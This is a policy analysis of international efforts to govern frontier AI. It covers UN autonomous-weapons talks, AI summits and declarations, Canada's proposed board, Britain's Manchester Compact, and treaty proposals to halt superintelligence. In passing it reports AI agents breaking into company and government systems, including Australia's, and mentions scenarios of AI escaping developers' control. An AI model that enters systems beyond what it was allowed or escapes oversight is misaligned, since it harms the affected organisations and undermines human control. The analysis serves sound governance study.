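The parties met in November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Russia also objected to the EU's right to speak, so the conference never formally adopted its agenda and spent the week in informal session.

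After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, on what the majority lost: the text does not contain the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that others might see it less favorably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

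No government has publicly cancelled or restricted a weapons programme because of the votes. After the first vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which had supported the resolution, were investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the use of drones able to choose their own targets had so far been limited. This could be due to unreliable technology as easily as to respect for the Assembly.

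This is a hard test, since armies value these weapons and several of the opponents are at war. But the United States has also voted against demands that would hardly have constrained it. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they presumably objected less to human control than to having the Assembly demand it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader text on military AI. The main practical result of that text was a round of informal meetings.

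### Can a majority make defiance more expensive?

Like the Ban Treaty's campaigners, supporters of these votes hope to make defiance disreputable. They don't expect Russia to obey a resolution, but repeated majorities would establish a norm, a shared expectation of how a respectable state behaves. The consequences of violating it could then grow, even for a government that never accepts it.

Anti-personnel landmines are the usual example. In May 1996 the parties to the same Geneva convention failed to agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate one outside the convention, and in December the Assembly voted 156 to none, with ten abstentions, to pursue an agreement. A year later 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out.

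American policy nevertheless moved towards the treaty. The United States stopped producing these mines in 1997, and in 2014 President Obama ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean peninsula. Most NATO members had joined the treaty, so their soldiers could not help American forces lay mines. Worldwide, recorded deaths and injuries from landmines and similar explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, partly because deminers cleared old minefields.

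The Assembly deserves only some of the credit. Congress had already halted American exports of these mines in 1992, after a domestic campaign. The treaty also had more effect than the vote, because it legally obliged America's allies to refuse.

The norm restrained governments while they thought they could manage without mines, but it has since weakened. President Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine two years later. In December 2025 the Assembly backed the treaty by 159 votes to one, with 19 abstentions. Within three months Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

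American and Chinese leaders do not think they can manage without frontier AI, so a norm against building more powerful models would probably have little effect on them. A norm that developers promptly tell a foreign government when one of their agents has entered its systems, as happened to Australia, might have more effect. Complying would burden a company very little, and refusing would be hard to defend in public.

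If talks in Geneva produce nothing in the next two years, the countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one elsewhere. Rauf thinks they are increasingly prepared to do so. He compares this to the Oslo Process, in which a group of states left the same forum and agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The major military powers would probably stay out of such a treaty at first, as they did with landmines.

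### Leicht's reply

In 2025, campaigners launched a call at the UN for AI "red lines", internationally agreed limits that no developer or user may cross. Leicht criticises the call, arguing that the UN has "no real power" over an issue when a major power resists. Some supporters accept that the call has no force today, but think politicians will be able to use it once AI becomes urgent. Leicht doubts that most of the powerful people who decide on AI have heard of it. Leicht also thinks no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because the subject is too polarised and too strategically important, and defying foreigners is an easy way to win votes.

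The record on autonomous weapons supports Leicht's claim. More than 160 votes in the General Assembly were not enough to get the word "negotiate" into a text in Geneva. The landmine case suggests the claim is too absolute, since the United States changed its conduct under a treaty it had refused to join. But Obama's decision came 17 years after the Ottawa treaty, and AI companies replace their best models within months.

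The supporters' prediction about urgency has also had an early test. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into companies and government systems, and most leaders who spoke at the Assembly mentioned AI. The United States still rejected global governance. A worse accident could change that, and an already agreed text would then save time, though the United States might prefer to write its own.

### What the majority wants

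Even if the Assembly had more power, many of its members might not use it to slow AI down. In one debate in the economic committee, UN officials and governments called for urgent action on the widening digital gap between rich and poor countries, according to the United Nations. Cuba supported the Russian draft in November 2026, arguing that developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov told reporters that AI should not be the monopoly of chosen states or companies, the state outlet Vesti.ru reported. The reported debate on the draft did not address catastrophic accidents.

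These priorities are reasonable for a government that has to choose. Fewer than half of Africans use the internet, and their governments can see the harm this does every day, whereas experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. But a developer state can easily satisfy a government that mainly wants access. China or the United States can offer it training courses and cheap computing power without testing a model any more carefully, and may get its vote in return.

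European governments that care more about safety could compete for the same votes. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Paying for those delegations would cost Europe very little. Training their officials to evaluate models would meet a demand for skills and let more governments judge the danger for themselves.

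## Summits, joint declarations and withheld approval

A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution without the United States and China, but an AI summit loses most of its point if they and their companies stay away, so host governments have worked hard to attract them. The guests also benefit. A chief executive who appears beside a prime minister looks responsible, meets officials who buy software and approve data centres, and can help shape a voluntary text that may postpone a law. A visiting government gets an audience for its own policy.

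Other countries could withhold these benefits by staying away, refusing to sign, declining to host or leaving a company off the guest list. This threat is easier to believe than the threat of a Dutch or Korean embargo, because the countries would lose almost nothing by carrying it out. But the penalty is also much smaller, and a developer that expects to gain a lot from moving fast may accept it.

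### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

| Summit | Subject of the main text | What companies offered | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Government testing before release | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Shared risk thresholds | Safety frameworks with limits | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Mainly investment | Refused | Signed |
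| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Data on how people use AI, tests in more languages | Signed | Signed |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the EU acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to study the most capable models, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) describes their plans to work on shared safety standards. Quartz reported that Britain's foreign secretary also announced a $100 million fund, with American and other support, to help African countries share in the benefits of AI.

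The companies were slow to keep their promise on testing. In spring 2024 most of them had reportedly not given the British institute access to a model before release. By the end of that year the two institutes had tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. This access is probably the most useful thing the summits have produced.

### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and four more joined later. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Emirati company G42. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level, and it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Companies have not made as strong a commitment at any summit since.

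When the Paris summit opened in February 2025, about a dozen of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Most of the Chinese signatories had not, and neither had Mistral. xAI released a draft, promised a final version within three months and published it after six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them, and it suffered no penalty.

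The promise to stop has fared worse. No company is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of it. Anthropic apparently plans to slow down only if the whole industry does, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that each company made individually.

The frameworks may have mattered more as a template for later laws. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier developers both require large developers to write a framework, and a company that has already published one can hardly argue that the requirement is unworkable. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit deserves credit mainly for those that other companies adopted afterwards.

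### How safety lost ground

The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, France's was the AI Action Summit, and India's was the AI Impact Summit. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

In Paris, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the summit as signalling a commitment to accelerating AI and finds that the appetite for significant regulation had waned. The United States refused to sign the final statement. A year later in New Delhi, it signed a text that more than 80 countries endorsed, but its delegation again rejected global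 governance of AI. The text was voluntary and placed no limit on any developer.

Summit hosts tend to measure success by the number of signatures, so they have a reason to remove from the declaration whatever a powerful guest dislikes. A country that cared about safety could counter this by refusing to sign a weak text.

### Britain's refusal in Paris

Britain is the only government known to have done something like this. It too declined to sign the Paris statement, even though it had started the summit series. A government spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. If that explanation is taken at face value, Britain, a non-developer state, withheld its signature because the terms were too weak.

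Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, but Downing Street denied this. Both explanations fit the timing, and the British government was then eager for American investment and a trade deal. Britain's refusal to sign would be better evidence of concern about safety if it had publicly proposed stronger wording and offered to sign it.

Britain's refusal to sign did not change the statement, which about 60 other countries had signed. A threat to withhold a signature can work only if the other side knows in advance what would secure the signature. The refusal also put pressure on France and India, which had written the text but could not have made an American developer test its models.

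There is no known case of a non-developer state refusing to host or attend an AI summit because of weak safety terms.

### The call of September 2026

After the accidents of summer 2026, leaders outside the AI race began to make more specific requests. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed it, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They made three requests:

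1. Companies should adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

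The signatories set no deadline or penalty. They called testing mandatory, but listed it among their requests to companies and did not ask governments to require it by law.

Several signatories could have said more. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany has the company that makes ASML's mirrors, and the Commission could already fine developers under the AI Act. The Emirati foreign minister also signed, but there is no public evidence that the UAE funds negotiating with OpenAI that autumn asked for the independent evaluation he had just endorsed.

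Neither the United States nor China signed the call. Britain, France and Japan had not signed at its launch either, though other leaders could still join. All three endorsed it indirectly in November by signing a declaration that listed the call among the efforts it built on.

President Trump responded to such ideas the next day in a speech to the General Assembly. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The leading developers were more welcoming. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. They may have meant it, but the request also carried little risk for them because the White House had just ruled such oversight out.

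Trump met President Xi Jinping on 25 September. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump wanted to leave AI regulation unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". On AI, they agreed only to continue a dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Xi's words resemble those of the Nordic call, but Chinese officials have used the phrase since at least 2023, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the call influenced him. The notification idea resembles the call's second request, but two rivals whose models can break into foreign systems have their own reasons to want it.

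### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and got companies as well as governments to sign a declaration on AI safety and security. The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists.

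The wording also changed. The Canadian version calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use improves on earlier texts, because the July accidents happened during tests inside companies, where the EU's AI Act may not apply. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

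The promise on outside testing is weaker than the September request, in which the leaders asked for mandatory tests and sufficient access for evaluators. In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing anything. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which requires little of a developer whose own government has set few. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing warnings.

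*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak to be effective. It sets no shared limits on risk and, unlike the Seoul commitments, includes no promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks are too high. Macron seems to have persuaded the companies to sign by accepting weaker terms.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, still took part in the discussion, since nobody required participants to sign. The United States could therefore hear what the others planned and argue against it without committing itself to anything.

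Only five of the twenty countries behind the September call were on the Dutch list. Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE were among those missing. The list came from a smaller meeting and the text was still open to new signatures, so their absence need not mean disagreement. But the countries that want safer AI have not yet settled on a single text or group.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

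Canada wants a permanent body, and Mark Carney, the prime minister, has discussed a Technology Stability Board for AI with other leaders. In September, The Canadian Press reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had raised the idea of such an organisation with his counterparts (*Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). A day later, Solomon spoke of working alongside partners and suggested that Canada was not taking a leading role (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). By 3 December he was more insistent and wanted something set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

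The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. It can't give orders either. Its members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators, who agree on standards, put them into their own laws and review one another's progress. This works fairly well because every major financial centre is represented, including New York, and because a bank needs permission from the local regulator wherever it does business. Most countries have no similar approval that they could withhold from an AI developer.

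A technology board without the United States would lack the only government that could inspect most frontier developers within its own borders. Its members could still pool incident reports and agree on what counts as an adequate test. If they allowed only models that passed the test into their markets, the board would affect companies' income. Neither Carney nor Solomon is known to have proposed such a restriction, or any other penalty for companies that ignore the board.

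The American government opposes new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, cites a White House official who said that Washington would press G20 members not to establish any before their leaders met in Miami in December. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and so has little reason to help a Canadian one. According to Uuk, the campaigners who called for full enforcement of the AI Act also asked EU leaders to back the Canadian board.

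### The Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, hopes to use the position to secure an agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

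The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation. He questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by phone in late November and planned to speak to Altman. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, but his office did not name any consequence for refusing.

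*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Brokers rarely threaten either side, and Burnham has also given up a penalty he could have imposed without anyone's agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international deal before introducing its own AI law. A bill requiring tests of any frontier model sold in Britain would give developers a reason to prefer a common standard. It would also annoy Washington, whose support Burnham wants, and the British market is too small for the bill alone to put much pressure on developers.

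Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used the G20 in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Unlike Burnham, Brown was dealing with an American government that also wanted a common response, because the banking crisis had already badly damaged the American economy. Enikos lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions inside the British government as obstacles to the compact.

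In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. That is true of any agreement that would directly restrain their developers, but a narrower one could go ahead without them, as a G20 declaration did without the United States. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg and objected to the others issuing a joint declaration in its absence, but nearly all of them adopted one anyway. Trump then said that South Africa would not be invited to the next summit, in Miami. Britain could likewise publish a compact without American approval, but it would risk punishment, and the compact would need to include measures its members could carry out themselves.

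### The EU's search for a global agreement

The European Commission is pursuing a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Its officials have so far failed to persuade Trump, but the midterm elections have raised their hopes. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen sees an opening, though a slow one, in working with the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

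Congress can pass a domestic law that requires testing, which would do more for Europeans than most declarations, but it can't make a president negotiate or sign an international agreement. Europeans have little to offer members of Congress, who answer to American voters. They can contribute evidence about incidents, including the responses that the Commission has demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic.

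### How much disapproval costs

Approval could serve as leverage because a developer has to attract customers, keep scarce researchers and obtain licences and building permits, all of which become harder if people think it is reckless. Google gave in to such pressure in 2018, when about 4,000 employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the pressure came from its own staff, not from foreign governments, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

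A foreign government can influence staff and customers only indirectly. Google and Meta did not join the Paris declaration in November, and neither is known to have lost a contract over it. The nine governments on the Dutch list could change that by buying AI services only from companies that accept outside testing. Burnham could also limit invitations to Manchester to executives whose companies let the AI Security Institute test their models before release. Like conditions on market access, these measures might persuade companies to accept a test that burdens them little, but not a long delay.

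States have less to lose from disapproval than companies do. Washington suffered no visible harm from refusing to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, and 35 countries signed its statement in favour of "pro-growth" AI rules the following year. Nothing of significance came of the meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). This suggests that great powers do not feel obliged to agree on anything to satisfy other countries. Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that international coordination on AI was close to impossible because the United States and China put national advantage first, and advised governments to prepare for action after a crisis.

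Yet the American government takes these efforts seriously. It lobbied G20 members in advance against new oversight bodies, much as it had lobbied allies against the nuclear Ban Treaty, and it sent a cabinet member to join Macron's discussion. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy*, reports that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI policy even while it was divided at home. The administration therefore values foreign support, and a well-supported alternative might help the officials in Washington who already favour more testing.

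Washington directed its lobbying at institutions, though, and made no comparable effort to stop anyone from signing the September call. An institution can collect evidence, set a standard and eventually advise its members to refuse a model. American officials seem to worry that other countries might act together, but very little about their opinions.

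## A proposed treaty among non-developer states to stop superintelligence

In 2025, researchers at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed an agreement that middle powers could make without the United States or China and then use to stop both from building superintelligence. The proposal consists largely of penalties, whereas the declarations of 2026 set none for developers that ignored them. No government is publicly known to have endorsed the proposal.

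### Why middle powers could lose whichever superpower wins

The case for the treaty rests on an earlier paper from the same group. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research itself. Whoever has the best models would then also improve them fastest, and the leader's advantage would grow until it could overpower every other state. The group expects the superpowers to race for this advantage, with one of three results: one superpower gains permanent dominance, a trailing one attacks the leader while it still can, or the developers lose control of their systems and humanity dies out or loses its power for good.

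A middle power lacks the resources to compete in such a race. Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but the authors think the superpowers would build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". That leaves what they call the Vassal's Wager: allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. That superpower would have to finish first, keep control of its systems, avoid a war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. If a government put the chances of these four outcomes at 50, 70, 80 and 70 percent, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, it would give the wager about a one in five chance of succeeding.

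These odds depend on a lead in AI continuing to grow. If rivals can copy or steal each advance, or if research runs into obstacles that AI can't remove, several countries might stay close together, and a middle power would have less reason to risk a trade war. An essay from Forethought, a research group that takes superintelligence just as seriously, recommends a different course. It advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI, build the factories, robots and chips that make powerful AI more useful, and then try to ensure that any superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This strategy is a more careful version of the Vassal's Wager and would not slow the race.

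### What members would have to do

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then it would not bind them, so a government could show its willingness to take part without provoking Washington or bearing the burden of a coalition too small to matter.

Members would also accept inspections to prove that they were not building superintelligence themselves. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents.

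Heavier penalties would apply to anyone who pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system. The agreement would list the limits in advance, with a countermeasure for each. As a country crossed successive limits, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. They would act together, so that the target knew what to expect and could not blame any one member for moving first. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to use force in self-defence.

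According to the proposal, the coalition would grow by itself after a certain point, because each new member increases the disadvantage of staying outside. Eventually, if either superpower joined, the other could be left isolated and badly weakened, so neither would want to be last. China might have more reason to join first, because it is behind in the race and a halt would stop the American lead from growing. Since the export restrictions apply only to non-members, joining might also give China a claim to equipment that it can't buy now. The United States could easily conclude from this that the plan favours China.

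Members would also have to know when someone had crossed a limit. Inspectors could visit Dutch or Indian data centres but not American or Chinese ones. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and that anyone can follow their construction on satellite images. But the images don't show what the chips inside are training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats verification, and whether states would accept the monitoring it requires, as a key issue for any ban. A coalition of outsiders would have to base embargoes on leaks and intelligence reports, which some members might not believe.

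### Who could reach the threshold

The IMF estimates that world output was about $117 trillion in 2025, and the UN put the population at about 8.2 billion. Members would therefore together need about $23 trillion of output and 1.65 billion people. The figures in this table are rounded.

| Group | Output | Population | Reaches both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | $25 trillion (22%) | 1.9 billion (23%) | Yes |
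| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea | $34 trillion (29%) | 0.7 billion (9%) | No |
| The same five, with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines | $40 trillion (34%) | 1.7 billion (21%) | Yes |

The EU and India could thus bring the treaty into force on their own. India would supply most of the people, and the EU would supply ASML's machines and most of the money.

The proposed treaty is very unlikely to be adopted at present. India signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains in November 2026 and has resisted treaty negotiations even on autonomous weapons. The EU can impose sanctions only if all 27 of its governments agree, so any one of them could block an embargo on the United States. India and the EU would also lose access to nearly every frontier model as soon as the treaty's import restrictions applied, including the models they use to defend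 their networks.

Without India, the population requirement is much harder to meet than the GDP requirement. The rich democracies would have to recruit several large developing countries, most of which want more access to AI. The parties to the nuclear Ban Treaty, by contrast, probably have enough people but only about half the necessary GDP.

Output and population are also poor measures of power over AI developers. The second group in the table fails the test, but its Japanese and South Korean suppliers would let it hurt developers far more than the EU and India could. A threshold based on shares of the chip supply might work better.

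Some campaigners want countries to act without waiting for any threshold. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements and to halt the most dangerous research immediately. A country that did this without others would have to face any retaliation by itself.

### MIRI's draft starts with the superpowers

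MIRI has written a much more detailed agreement that starts with the frontier AI developers instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its governing council. Other countries with power or special leverage over AI could be added later, but the drafters want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

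The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the draft's upper limit. People could keep using existing models. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities.

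The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today, so a limit on computing alone would not work for long.

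MIRI chose the United States and China because a halt that leaves out either of them would fail quickly. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without other countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also think the two governments together could persuade or force nearly every other country to join, which is far more plausible for them than for the European Union and India.

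MIRI admits that neither superpower's government was worried enough in 2025 to agree, so it proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building. Its plan therefore lacks a way to bring in the superpowers, while the Conjecture and ControlAI plan consists mostly of ways to do so. The two could be combined, and the Conjecture and ControlAI plan suggests borrowing MIRI's articles on verification for its inspection system.

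Other recent plans also begin with the great powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. ControlAI itself has moved in this direction. In June 2026 its founder, Miotti, wrote that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on a treaty. Miotti also reported that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers were warning of the danger and calling for binding limits, up to a ban, though only their governments can sign a treaty.

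### Why coalitions tend to stay small

No court can force a country to remain in a treaty like this, so the treaty keeps its members only if each prefers staying to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty.

Suppose each of a hundred states can take a precaution that costs it 3.5 and benefits every state, including itself, by 1. If all of them took it, each would have a net gain of 96.5. But a state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5, and three states acting together would each have a net loss of 0.5. Four is the smallest group whose members would gain. That group is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop taking the precaution, and the leaver would lose its net gain of 0.5. A group of five is unstable because the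 other four would continue if one left, so the leaver would save 3.5 and lose only 1.

The treaty therefore ends up with four members. If the precaution were worth 2 to every state, the stable group would shrink to two. Barrett found a similar pattern in his models, where treaties tend to achieve least when cooperation would bring the largest gains. So fear of AI alone might not hold a coalition together, because a frightened government would still prefer others to confront Washington.

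Trade penalties can change this. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.05. With thirty members, an outsider loses 1.5, which is less than the 2.5 it would lose by joining, after counting the benefit to itself, so it stays out. With sixty members it loses 3, so it joins, as does every other outsider in its position. The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal aims for this tipping point, and its threshold would spare early members the period when the coalition is too small to draw others in.

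The same example shows why the superpowers might stay out. If a superpower would lose 30 by giving up the race, even 98 members could impose a penalty of only 4.9. The coalition would need restrictions that hurt a superpower many times more than they hurt an ordinary outsider, so it would depend heavily on the few members that control chip supplies.

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) models a club of countries that adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the model, which has fifteen regions, a tariff of a few percent secured nearly full participation at a price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At $100 per tonne, even a 10 percent tariff did not. As with conditions on market access, moderate penalties worked for moderate demands, but a halt to superintelligence would be a very large demand.

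Nordhaus also relied on two conditions that an AI coalition would lack. First, his penalty was a tariff, which can benefit the country that charges it, while a ban on exporting chip machines or importing AI services harms the country that imposes it. Second, he wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation against club members. The United States would be free to retaliate against an AI coalition and has often threatened retaliation over much milder rules.

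### What the Montreal Protocol did differently

The most successful treaty with trade penalties is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the world's supply of these chemicals. It took effect in January 1989.

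Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A country with an export industry therefore risked losing customers if it stayed out. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to cover the poorer members' additional costs. They promised $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every country had joined.

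The Conjecture and ControlAI plan resembles the Montreal Protocol in its trade restrictions and its threshold for taking effect. But Montreal's threshold counted use of ozone-depleting chemicals, so the treaty could not take effect without the main producers and users, which then put pressure on smaller countries. Under the AI plan, smaller countries would instead put pressure on the main AI-developing countries.

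The United States also wanted the ozone treaty. A 1988 US government study estimated that the benefits of restricting ozone-depleting chemicals would be roughly sixty times the cost, even if no other country acted. Manufacturers were already developing substitutes that they could sell at a profit. Safer, more specialised AI could replace some of the economic benefit of superintelligence, but nobody has a substitute that would give a government the power it expects superintelligence to bring.

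The ozone fund would be easier to copy. If the rich democracies in the table contributed 0.05 percent of their output, they would raise about $17 billion a year, more than the ozone fund has received in total. The money could compensate poorer members for AI services they gave up and help recruit the large populations that the treaty needs.

### How long an agreement should last

Governments will also want to know when they can leave the treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this question for a limit on training signed by NATO's members and China. Finke compared earlier treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

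Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose tests for relaxing the limit. The tests would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the tests, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This staged approach follows the ozone negotiations, where a convention in 1985 committed countries to research and the protocol added limits two years later. AI is developing much faster, so Finke would apply the limit from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be negotiated later.

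A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and a member would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. The draft that MIRI explains in a post on non-member states is much stricter. A country that leaves must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the remaining members may still act against it if it then races for superintelligence.

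The choice is harder for a coalition of middle powers. An easy exit would encourage governments to sign, but it would also give Washington a date by which to persuade each of them to leave. A five-year term might end just as the superpowers finished building their own supply chains. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply in his scenario. Reputation might do less to keep a middle power in the treaty, since a government that left under American pressure could expect sympathy from allies in the same position.

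### Could Washington pick members off one by one?

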